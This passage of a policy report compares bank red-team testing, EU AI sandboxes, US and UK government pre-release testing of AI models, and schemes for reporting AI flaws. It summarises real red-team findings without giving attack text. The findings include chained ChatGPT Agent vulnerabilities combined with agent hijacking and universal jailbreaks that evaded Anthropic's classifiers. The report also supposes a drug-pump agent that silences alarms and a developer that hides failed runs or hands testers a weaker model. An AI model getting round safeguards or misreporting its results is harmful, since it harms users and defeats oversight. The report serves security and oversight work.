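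### Why nobody passes or fails

Neither framework gives a firm a pass or fail mark. The ECB describes TIBER-EU as a way for a firm to learn its strengths and weaknesses, and calls each test a snapshot rather than a comprehensive assessment.

A mark would also be hard to interpret. Suppose one bank stops the testers at its outer defences and refuses them a leg-up, while another lets them in and they reach four of five flags. The first bank would score better even though the second would know more about its weaknesses. A pass mark would encourage banks to choose a narrow scope, hire less aggressive testers and withhold help from them.

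The regulator judges whether the bank ran the test properly. Under TIBER-EU, a test that meets the requirements earns an attestation, a signed statement that authorities in other EU countries can accept instead of demanding their own test. The test manager can refuse to recognise a test if someone compromised its secrecy, quality or safety. The ECB can also require the large banks under DORA to repeat a test. An attestation is evidence that the test was valid, so a bank can earn one even if the testers captured every flag.

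The findings have consequences even though banks receive no mark. CBEST regulators use them to assess the firm's security, and the ECB passes test results to the team that supervises the bank. Neither framework offers a waiver of penalties like the FAA's for pilots. A bank's main reassurance is that the regulator expects to see weaknesses and will judge the bank largely on how it fixes them.

### What the 2025 tests found

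The regulators publish lessons from CBEST every year without naming the firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which it counts 469 successful attack tactics, or about 36 per test. The weaknesses fall into five areas:

- **Infrastructure and data:** firms had unpatched or poorly configured systems, or stored sensitive data without strong encryption.
- **Identity and access:** firms allowed weak passwords and gave some accounts more power than they needed.
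- **Detection and response:** poorly tuned monitoring missed the early stages of attacks or the removal of data.
- **Networks:** firms failed to separate critical systems, or left development systems connected to live ones.
- **Staff and culture:** employees fell for fraudulent messages or kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks did not check callers' identities.

The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff or a malicious insider. Most of the weaknesses were basic, and the firms could have found them without simulating an attack by a foreign intelligence service. The regulators advise firms to look for the causes of repeated faults, such as poor records of which systems they own, instead of fixing each fault in isolation.

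The figure of 469 is a poor measure of how secure British finance is. The report omits how many tactics failed, how many of the successes followed a leg-up, and how many of the 13 firms had each weakness. It also gives no evidence on whether firms suffer fewer real breaches after a test. Firms rated their own threat intelligence work above the target in every category, yet the testers kept getting through, so those ratings are no substitute for the missing evidence.

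Similar faults appear year after year. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) noted that the findings "again" showed the importance of basic security. This suggests that publishing general lessons has not been enough to make other firms act on them, possibly because a bank that reads about weak passwords elsewhere assumes its own are better. The repetition doesn't prove that repairs fail, because the regulators test different firms each year.

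Anonymity also limits what others can learn. If testers find a flaw in a product that many banks use, the other banks need the product's name, which a general warning about suppliers won't include. The annual report therefore can't replace coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, also encourages firms to share information directly through an industry group.

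### AI regulatory sandboxes

Article 57 of the AI Act requires each EU member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed it to 2 August 2027.

Spain started early. In April 2025 it selected 12 AI systems for a pilot, and it used the results to write compliance guides for other companies. Data protection authorities in France, Denmark and Luxembourg have also run sandboxes that accept AI projects, mainly to help companies comply with privacy law. A sandbox gives the protections of Article 57 only if it meets the AI Act's requirements.

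#### From application to exit report

Suppose the pump company wants to sell its agent to European hospitals. It applies to a national authority for a place in a sandbox, and the authority must give its decision within three months. Small companies and start-ups generally take part free of charge.

The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the aims, conditions, timetable and methods. The plan might begin with simulated patients and later allow a supervised trial on a ward, with a nurse approving each change of dose. The authority advises the company on how to comply with the law and helps it identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Data protection authorities must also take part if the agent processes personal data, as it would on a ward.

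If the agent gives an overdose in simulation, the company must reduce the risk adequately before continuing. If no effective remedy is possible, the authority can suspend the test or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently. It must then inform the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI. If the agent seriously harms a patient in the ward trial, the AI Act's separate duty to report serious incidents may also apply.

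At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The company can use it as evidence when it seeks approval for the agent. The bodies that assess AI products must take the report into account positively, aiming to speed up approval to a reasonable extent. But the report is not itself an approval, and the agent must still meet every requirement that applies to it.

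#### The liability rule

Article 57(12) protects a company from administrative fines under the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to fines under other laws, such as privacy laws, only if the authorities responsible for those laws actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

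The company remains liable for any damage its experiments cause to other people. If a patient in the ward trial receives an overdose, the patient can sue even if the company did everything the authority asked. If an engineer removed the nurse's approval step without permission, the company would also lose its protection from fines.

The rule protects the company only from fines. An authority can still order changes or stop the test, and the AI Act doesn't guarantee that the company's records will be kept out of a court case. The protection could be valuable, since breaches of many of the Act's duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. It matters less for now because the Omnibus also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

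### What a company gets for its candour

| | Bank attack test | AI sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to take part | Usually a regulator's request or a legal duty | The company's own application |
| System tested | Live | Not yet on sale, sometimes in real conditions |
| Who looks for faults | Mainly outside testers | Mainly the company, under supervision |
| Protection | Secrecy and no pass or fail mark | No AI Act fines if it meets the conditions |
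| Benefit to the company | A repair plan and, in the EU, an attestation | Official guidance and an exit report |
| What others learn | Anonymous findings | The authority's annual report, and the exit report if both sides agree to publish it |

In the inequality from the first section, b + pS > L + C, bank tests mainly raise p, the chance that a hidden fault comes out. A bank that knows about the password in the spreadsheet gains little from hiding it if testers are likely to find it. AI sandboxes mainly lower L, the legal cost of reporting, by removing the threat of some fines, but companies can still be sued.

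A sandbox is therefore less likely than a bank test to give the authority complete results. Article 57 doesn't require independent testers, so the authority might see only the results that the pump company chooses to show. If the company ran 400 simulations and handed over only the 397 successful ones, the authority would have no reason to suspect a problem with the agent. The sandbox plan could largely prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and requiring complete logs. It could also bring in outside testers.

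A bank can expect its regulator to publish the general lesson from its test, but an AI company can keep its sandbox exit report private. National authorities must still publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or summaries of those reports, covering incidents and lessons. These could serve the same purpose as the CBEST reports if they describe failures in enough detail.

### Is the regulator too close to the company?

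Critics can argue that a regulator that helps run a test loses its independence. Officials who approved the test's scope and attended weekly meetings may be reluctant to admit that it missed something. They may also come to sympathise with the company's staff, or find it awkward to punish the company for a risk the officials themselves accepted.

TIBER-EU addresses this partly by separating roles. The ECB strongly encourages authorities not to let the officials who oversee a bank's test also supervise the bank. The test manager is not accountable for the results or the repairs, so they have less reason to defend them. Some countries may exclude supervisors from the test. This separation also makes it easier for a bank to be frank during the attack.

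Under complete separation, supervisors would never see the results, so they could not make a bank carry out its repairs. As a compromise for large banks under DORA, the ECB consults the supervisors on the scope and gives them the results and repair plan at the end. CBEST allows closer contact, with supervisors and cyber specialists in the same regulatory team. It relies more on the outside testers, whose findings would make it harder for a friendly supervisor to overlook a serious weakness.

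The objection is stronger against AI sandboxes. The same authority may advise a company, supervise its tests and later enforce the law against it. Sandboxes also exist partly to promote innovation, so officials may feel pressure to attract companies and help their products reach the market. And if a company follows an authority's bad advice in good faith, the authority cannot fine it, which is fair to the company but weakens the authority's power to enforce the law.

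The authority still has its other powers, including the power to stop a test, and an official who sees an agent switch off an alarm is better placed to act than one who never hears of it. An authority could reduce the risk of capture by assigning different staff to advice and enforcement, and by having outsiders review a sample of exit reports. Regulators could also publish how many tests they suspended and how many attestations they refused. Those counts would give outsiders some evidence of whether regulators ever say no, without identifying any company.

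## Government tests of unreleased AI models

Two government bodies test AI models before the public can use them: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both depend on voluntary agreements with AI developers, whereas the European Central Bank can order a large bank to undergo a cyber test.

### The agreements

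The first US agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It signed them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements let the institute examine each company's major new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as memoranda that are not legally binding, so a company could stop cooperating without breaking a contract. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

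In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit new instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The table below draws on that announcement and on the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

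| Subject | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Access | CAISI can test models before and after release | How early a test starts, how long it lasts and who picks the version |
| Safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards | Which models, and how often developers decline |
| Classified work | The agreements support testing in classified environments | What CAISI tests there |
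| Secrecy | Evaluators from across government may take part | Who may see a finding, and whether CAISI may warn other developers |
| Publication | The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency | Whether the renegotiated agreements do |

Testers want models without safeguards because they can't measure a model's knowledge of weapons if it refuses to discuss them. A model without safeguards would also be valuable to a criminal, so a developer that hands one over has to trust the institute's security.

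The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published less about its terms. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the work voluntary and says the companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The companies give a fuller account. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company provided resources including prototypes of safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies on biological misuse, and the step-by-step reasoning of the models that monitor users for such misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company also let testers see live scores from its filters, so they could tell how close each attack came to succeeding.

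CAISI's tests focus on national security questions, such as whether a model can help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Such a test might not reveal that the drug-pump agent silences alarms, because the agent's language model would be tested without being connected to a pump.

### Two findings, from discovery to repair

#### The ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that can use a computer and websites on a person's behalf. CAISI received early access in 2025 so its staff could learn how the system worked. They later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used these to take control of the computer systems the agent was using during a session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to.

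CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. They then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A company that reported only flaws it knew how to exploit would have left these out, at least at first.

CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Software makers often take weeks or months to fix flaws, but OpenAI runs the service itself and did not have to wait for thousands of customers to install a patch. OpenAI told the public on 12 September 2025. CAISI published its own statement, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (NIST, 2025), on 25 September and referred readers to the companies for details. Neither account mentions a private warning to other makers of AI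 agents, whose products might have had similar weaknesses.

The case is good evidence that government testers can find serious flaws a developer has missed, but weaker evidence for testing before release, because CAISI apparently found the flaws in a product people were already using.

#### The weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards

The second case concerns Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions with models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released, and continued to test the filters afterwards.

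The testers found several ways to get harmful requests past the filters. Some misled the filters, and others disguised the request. The most serious was a universal jailbreak, a technique that works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic concluded that patching this technique would not stop related ones, so it rebuilt its safeguard architecture. It also patched the filters against misleading instructions and improved their detection of disguised requests. The testers had used an automated system to produce another universal jailbreak, and Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

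Anthropic does not say which institute found which weakness. It also gives no repair times, so outsiders can't tell how long users of a released model could have exploited each weakness. Anthropic told the public on the same day as OpenAI, and its account doesn't mention private warnings to other developers either.

#### How far to trust these accounts

UK AISI's work with OpenAI suggests why repeated tests help. From May 2025, the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, strengthened its safeguards, and gave UK AISI the new versions to test again. By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings and would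 probably have led OpenAI to ban an ordinary user.

OpenAI had switched off those bans for the institute, which also knew more about the safeguards than real attackers would have. The number of findings therefore overstates how easily a criminal could have succeeded. The privileged access still let OpenAI repair weaknesses that outsiders might have needed much longer to find.

Both companies chose which findings to publish and presented them as successes. The institutes' own statements add little to the companies' accounts. If a developer disputed a finding or released a model without fixing the problem, the public would probably not hear about it.

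### What the count of evaluations leaves out

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. This shows that developers were giving the government regular access. NIST does not name the models, give dates or results, or separate tests done before release from later ones. Some models may have been tested more than once, so the number of models evaluated is unclear.

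The count is also hard to interpret without the total number of major models that developers released over the same period. Forty tests would suggest much broader coverage if that total were 60 than if it were 200. More useful figures would be the share of major releases that CAISI tested beforehand, the number of serious flaws it found, and the number that developers fixed before release.

Nor does the count show how thorough each evaluation was, which matters because testers need many runs to find rare failures. If a failure occurs independently in a share q of runs, the chance that a tester sees it at least once in n runs is

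1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The pump agent gave an overdose in 3 of 400 runs, or 0.75%. At that rate, a tester would have a 53% chance of seeing at least one overdose in 100 runs and a 95% chance in 400. If the failure were ten times rarer, the chance in 400 runs would be only 26%, and the tester would need about 4,000 runs to reach 95%.

This is why critics worry about staff and computing power. A small team with a fixed number of days can make a limited number of runs, which it must divide among many possible dangers. The announcements of CAISI's agreements give no figures for either resource. Expertise can make up for some of the shortage, as it did when CAISI's staff realised that two apparently harmless flaws could be combined. It helps less with a failure that occurs at random once in thousands of runs.

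### The review framework in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026), concern about Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the order. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because it could expose vulnerabilities in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. The order also created the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities now known as Gold Eagle.

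Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary review. A developer can first ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, using a threshold set through a classified process for measuring how capable models are at cyber operations. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

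The order's 30 days come before a developer releases a model to selected organisations, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected hospitals and banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. Anthropic had already released Mythos in stages. It gave the model to roughly 50 organisations in April and announced an expansion to about 200 on the day Trump signed the order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

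The 30-day limit was a compromise after technology companies pushed for less than the 90 days allowed in an earlier draft. The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software and AI companies, welcomed the voluntary and phased approach, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. The Congressional Research Service, however, warned that the review could miss dangers if major developers don't take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It also noted that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for work such as benchmarking.

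#### CAISI's place in the new review

The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It mentions the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, only as someone for them to consult. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised in June.

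The Journal also reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether the pause has ended.

#### Where the framework stands

A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff met with companies on 4 August to discuss it. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

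The White House planned to share the details of its AI testing framework only with participating companies, and the order doesn't require it to publish them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders therefore don't know which models qualify, who the trusted partners are, or what happens when a test reveals a serious danger.

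The administration has since put more public emphasis on a separate voluntary accord, which six companies signed on 29 September. It relies on the companies' own controls and on outside auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move away from the government scrutiny envisaged in the June order. The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors could check a company's controls throughout the year, unlike a 30-day test. But the company hires them, and they may lack the NSA's knowledge of hostile states.

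### Can the government stop a release?

The order gives the government no power to block a model's release. It states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for releasing one. If testers found a serious danger on the last day of the review, they could ask the developer to delay the release but could not use the order to require it.

The government has other powers, however. In June 2026, it applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This effectively took them off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials to strengthen the models' security. OpenAI then worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model the same month.

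These events weaken the criticism that developers face no pressure to take part in the tests, but they also make the tests less voluntary than they look. A developer may cooperate because it values the findings, or because it fears export controls if it refuses. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* raised doubts about whether participation was voluntary when Trump signed the order, citing the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

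A developer that expects its own report to trigger export controls might also give testers a less capable version of its model or avoid tests that could reveal the worst behaviour. Clear rules on when the government will intervene would reduce developers' uncertainty, but companies outside the framework can't know whether such rules exist.

Officials also gain influence by choosing the trusted partners. According to Mondaq, the order contains no criteria for choosing them. Early access to a powerful model could be very valuable to a bank or security company, so officials could use it to reward companies they favour. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but published criteria would make it easier to detect.

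Compulsory testing would solve the problem of developers that decline to take part voluntarily. OpenAI has called for a law requiring CAISI to test the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI had genuine safety concerns but also stood to gain, because large companies can afford such reviews more easily than small ones and the rules could shut Chinese competitors out of the US market. CAISI would still need enough staff to test every covered model, or a backlog could delay releases.

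### How much secrecy the tests need

The strongest argument for confidentiality is that developers would otherwise give testers less access. The two institutes found many of the flaws they reported because they had models without safeguards, filter designs and access to internal monitoring. A leak of this material would help attackers and competitors. A developer that expected CAISI to publish everything might offer only the version that any customer can buy, and testers would find fewer flaws.

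Confidentiality also depends on physical and digital security. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could become a target. Tests can go wrong too, and UK AISI had its own incident in July 2026.

The order says government access should be subject to appropriate protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. But it also says it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer whose secrets leaked would therefore have to rely on another law or its own agreement. CISA 2015 might not help much, because a developer that reports a vulnerability to CAISI is not using the Homeland Security channel that the law's liability shield generally requires.

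The government could publish the framework's procedure without revealing the threshold for a covered model, which is already classified separately. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling". The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* objects that only the participating companies know what the framework contains. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right has asked for publication. Companies that know the rules can prepare a model for review during development, while their smaller competitors have to guess what the rules are.

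Findings are harder to publish than rules. Anonymous annual summaries, like those of British bank tests, are one option, but CAISI has announced agreements with only five developers, so a description of an unusual flaw could identify one of them.

The September 2025 accounts suggest a workable alternative for flaws that a developer has already fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic named themselves and described the weaknesses in their systems in general terms, and both institutes kept their access afterwards. CAISI could ask for a similar account of every serious finding within a set period after the repair, and publish the number of findings not yet fixed. Other developers would learn which kinds of attack to check for, and the public could see whether developers were leaving known flaws unfixed.

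## Reporting flaws in AI models: from DEF CON to FLARE-AI

CAISI and UK AISI test models by agreement with the developers. Independent researchers and ordinary users also find dangerous behaviour, usually without such an agreement and often without knowing whom to tell. Since 2023, researchers have tried to build a reporting system for these outsiders, partly modelled on the system for disclosing software vulnerabilities. The latest attempt is FLARE-AI, a website launched in July 2026 that turns an account of a flaw into a standard report for several recipients.

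### Why AI flaws fit software disclosure badly

Disclosing a software vulnerability works best when a researcher can demonstrate it at will, the maker can repair it, and both agree that it needs repair. AI flaws often meet none of these conditions.

An AI model can answer the same request safely one time and dangerously the next. Suppose a researcher writes an instruction that gets a language model to approve a drug dose above the safe limit in 12 of 100 trials. At that rate, the developer's staff have a 53% chance of seeing no failures if they try it five times, and they may close the report. The rate is also uncertain, because 12 failures in 100 trials are consistent with a true rate of roughly 7% to 20%. If the developer then changes the model and sees no failures in 100 new trials, the true rate could still be about 3%. Developers can also update a model on their own servers without users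 noticing, so the flaw may disappear before anyone else examines it.

A prompt that exposes a flaw in one company's model may work on other companies' models. A flaw in a software library also affects many products, but coordinators can trace the library and ask its author for a fix. AI models can have the same flaw without sharing any code, and then each developer has to find its own fix.

A flaw in an AI model may have no complete fix. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but an AI developer usually has to retrain the model or add filters, and attackers may still find a variation that works. A 90-day deadline pressures the developer but can't guarantee a fix by then.

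People also disagree about which behaviour is a flaw. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy", which leaves room for argument about what the implicit policies are. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, addresses this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* by separating security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A weakness counts as a security vulnerability only if it is widely agreed to be undesirable, could reasonably lead to near-term harm if attackers used it, and has a feasible technical fix. Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities. It classes most problems with models' behaviour as behavioural flaws, including patterns that may harm users' wellbeing. Developers and critics would agree that an overdose is harmful, but they could reasonably disagree about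 how much a chatbot should flatter its users.

### Adapt the existing system or replace it?

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that applying existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". Their position paper deals with attacks on AI systems rather than accidents such as the original pump fault. Besides the lack of reliable fixes, they give several reasons:

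- **Secrecy:** developers keep their models and training data confidential, so outsiders often can't reproduce an attack.
- **Volume:** attackers can alter their inputs in hundreds of ways. Software companies involve engineers, lawyers and press officers in their response to a serious vulnerability, and could not do this for every successful input.
- **Cause:** the weakness may come from the training data, a reused model or the surrounding code, and it may be impossible to prove which.
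- **Context:** a vision system that confuses red with green is more dangerous in a car than at a supermarket checkout.

Bieringer and colleagues propose that reports focus on the weaknesses attackers actually exploit, since nearly all models are known to have some. Companies would share harmful inputs in batches to spread the cost of preparing defences. To protect a confidential model, a company could reproduce an attack on a public one, and an independent body would verify that the two cases matched. Other developers could then test for the weakness, but this works only if someone has correctly identified the cause, which the researchers say may be impossible.

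Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, takes the opposing view. She argues in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that AI researchers can adopt or adapt established security procedures. CERT/CC, which is part of the institute, can look for the same weakness in other companies' products, warn those companies and give the flaw a number in the CVE catalogue. The institute has an interest in keeping its role, but it also has decades of experience in getting competitors to cooperate.

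The two sides disagree less than the phrase "doomed to fail" suggests. McIlvenny accepts that some procedures need to change, and the independent body that *Mind the Gap* proposes would receive sensitive reports and control who sees them, much as CERT/CC does. Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database worked on both *Mind the Gap* and FLARE-AI, which sends reports to CERT/CC. *Mind the Gap* makes a good case against relying on patches and fixed deadlines, but its case against private warnings and central coordination is much weaker because its own proposals use both.

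### Two public tests at DEF CON

DEF CON is an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. In August 2023, it hosted an AI red-teaming exercise, in which people looked for faults in AI models by trying to make them fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) calls it the largest such exercise up to that time. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the event, counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations with models from eight companies.

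Each participant had 50 minutes and a list of challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. They submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, and judges awarded points. The contest showed that large numbers of people could quickly produce examples of failure. But a developer that receives a single successful conversation can't tell from it whether the model would fail again in one attempt out of two or one out of a thousand.

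The second event, in August 2024, focused on how to report flaws. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, offered its open-source language model, OLMo, as the target. According to Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024), participants reported flaws to the institute and explained how they got past the model's safeguards, and the institute accepted or rejected each report. The organisers counted 495 participants, far fewer than in 2023, but each had a harder task.

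Participants received a model card, a document describing what the model was for and what was in scope. They then had to run enough trials to show that the model didn't behave as described. An independent panel handled disputes. Accepted reports could earn a cash reward and lead the institute to correct the model's documentation, even if it couldn't fix the model.

This design offers a workable way to settle the dispute over what counts as a flaw, because both sides can compare the model's behaviour with a written standard. But the developer writes that standard, so a company could exclude medical advice from its model's intended uses and then reject a report about overdoses, even if it knew that hospitals used the model. The framework behind the event tried to prevent this by allowing common but unforeseen uses to count as in scope.

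The organisers drew lessons about reporting procedures, the documents those procedures require and the staff a developer needs to judge reports. Longpre and colleagues take the event as proof that outsiders can carry out structured testing on a large scale. However, the conditions were favourable because the Allen Institute had volunteered and its model was already public. Only one developer took part, so the event also couldn't show whether competitors would warn each other about a shared flaw.

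Both events tested models in isolation. Some failures, such as the pump fault, appear only when a model interacts with other software and with people, and Majumdar and colleagues object that this kind of testing misses them.

### The 2025 proposal

In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors set out a fuller plan in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It consists of a standard report for people to file when they find flaws, legal promises from AI companies, and a centre to coordinate disclosure.

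In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel explain that the standard report would identify the system, give the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name any policy it violates. For harmful outputs, the researcher should also measure how often they appear in response to relevant requests. This would help a developer tell whether a failure is rare or has been fixed.

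#### Promises not to sue

AI companies' terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection. A researcher who runs 100 trials on each of three models could break such a rule without harming anyone. Longpre and Appel therefore want companies to offer a safe harbour by publishing rules for testing and taking no legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke those rules. In 2024, many of the same researchers had also asked companies not to suspend the accounts of people who test in good faith, since a suspension can end a project even without a lawsuit.

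As in software, a company's legal promise to researchers binds only that company, and the US Justice Department's 2022 charging policy protects only research into security flaws. Companies' reward programmes have similar gaps. Longpre and colleagues report that Anthropic's programme for flaws in its safeguards was open only to invited researchers, and that OpenAI's concentrated on security. If a company's legal promise has the same limits as its reward programme, someone who finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice may get no reward and have no clear legal protection.

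A safe harbour would do little for the pump company. It mainly fears lawsuits from injured patients, and an AI developer can't promise on the patients' behalf that they won't sue.

#### A coordinating centre

The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports of flaws and pass them to everyone who could help, including model developers, suppliers of training data, websites that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of each flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and consider requests for more time.

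The centre would be most useful where a model is hidden inside other products. A researcher can't warn every hospital supplier that uses a model if the suppliers don't say which model they use. The centre might not know either, unless developers shared their customer lists. Developers may regard these lists as commercial secrets, so the centre would need strict confidentiality rules.

### FLARE-AI

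FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, puts part of this plan into practice. Its developers first reviewed 12 reporting systems: four run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, two run by CERT/CC and the US cybersecurity agency, and six from other bodies such as MITRE, Mozilla and the AI Incident Database. The three AI companies' forms accepted only reports about their own products. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while MITRE's had 53.

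Developers told the team that they need to know the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website, a direct software connection or another company's product. Most forms had only a field for the model's name or a free-text box for the details. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations may spend a day or more filling in forms, because recipients rarely pass reports on. The original inequality for companies looks different for this researcher, since the main burden of reporting may be time rather than lawsuits or lost sales.

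#### One flaw on the form

FLARE-AI's form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory: the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact, the time and an identifier for the reporter. Contact details are optional. The table shows how the researcher might report the overdose instruction, assuming it succeeded in 12 of 100 trials on each of three companies' models.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
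| Has harm already occurred? | No |
| Could someone with bad intent use the flaw? | Yes |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No |
| Systems | Three named models, with versions and means of access |
| Description | The model approves a dose above the stated limit; it should refuse |
| Frequency | 12 of 100 trials on each model, with dates and settings |
| Steps to reproduce | Supplied to recipients |
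| Impact | Physical harm, with separate ratings for individuals and society |
| People affected | Patients and hospital staff |
| Possible policy violation | Each company's rules on dangerous medical advice |
| Public disclosure | Not yet public; the researcher plans to publish later |

The first two answers make this a vulnerability report. If a patient had already suffered an overdose, FLARE-AI would classify it as an incident and show different questions. A "yes" to the third question would stop the submission and direct the researcher to the proper authorities, because possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence.

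FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients. For this flaw, the suggested recipients would probably include the three developers, CERT/CC and the public AI Vulnerability Database. The researcher chooses which of them receive the report, or downloads the file and sends it privately. CERT/CC would then review it much as it reviews reports of software flaws.

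The pump company could anonymously use the same form to warn the developer of its language model. Other manufacturers that use the model wouldn't automatically receive the warning, because FLARE-AI's developers have left tracing flaws through supply chains for future work.

#### Evaluation and reach

The developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some were security researchers, who used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found. They pointed out ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the team changed the form. People reporting flaws wanted fewer questions, while those receiving the reports wanted more detail, so most fields are optional or appear only when relevant.

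These sessions show that experts can complete the form, and they probably made it easier to use, but they don't show that FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or helps companies repair them faster. Longpre and colleagues list reporting rates and the speed of handling reports as subjects for later research. Most of the organisations consulted were in North America and Europe, so the form may work less well for people reporting flaws elsewhere.

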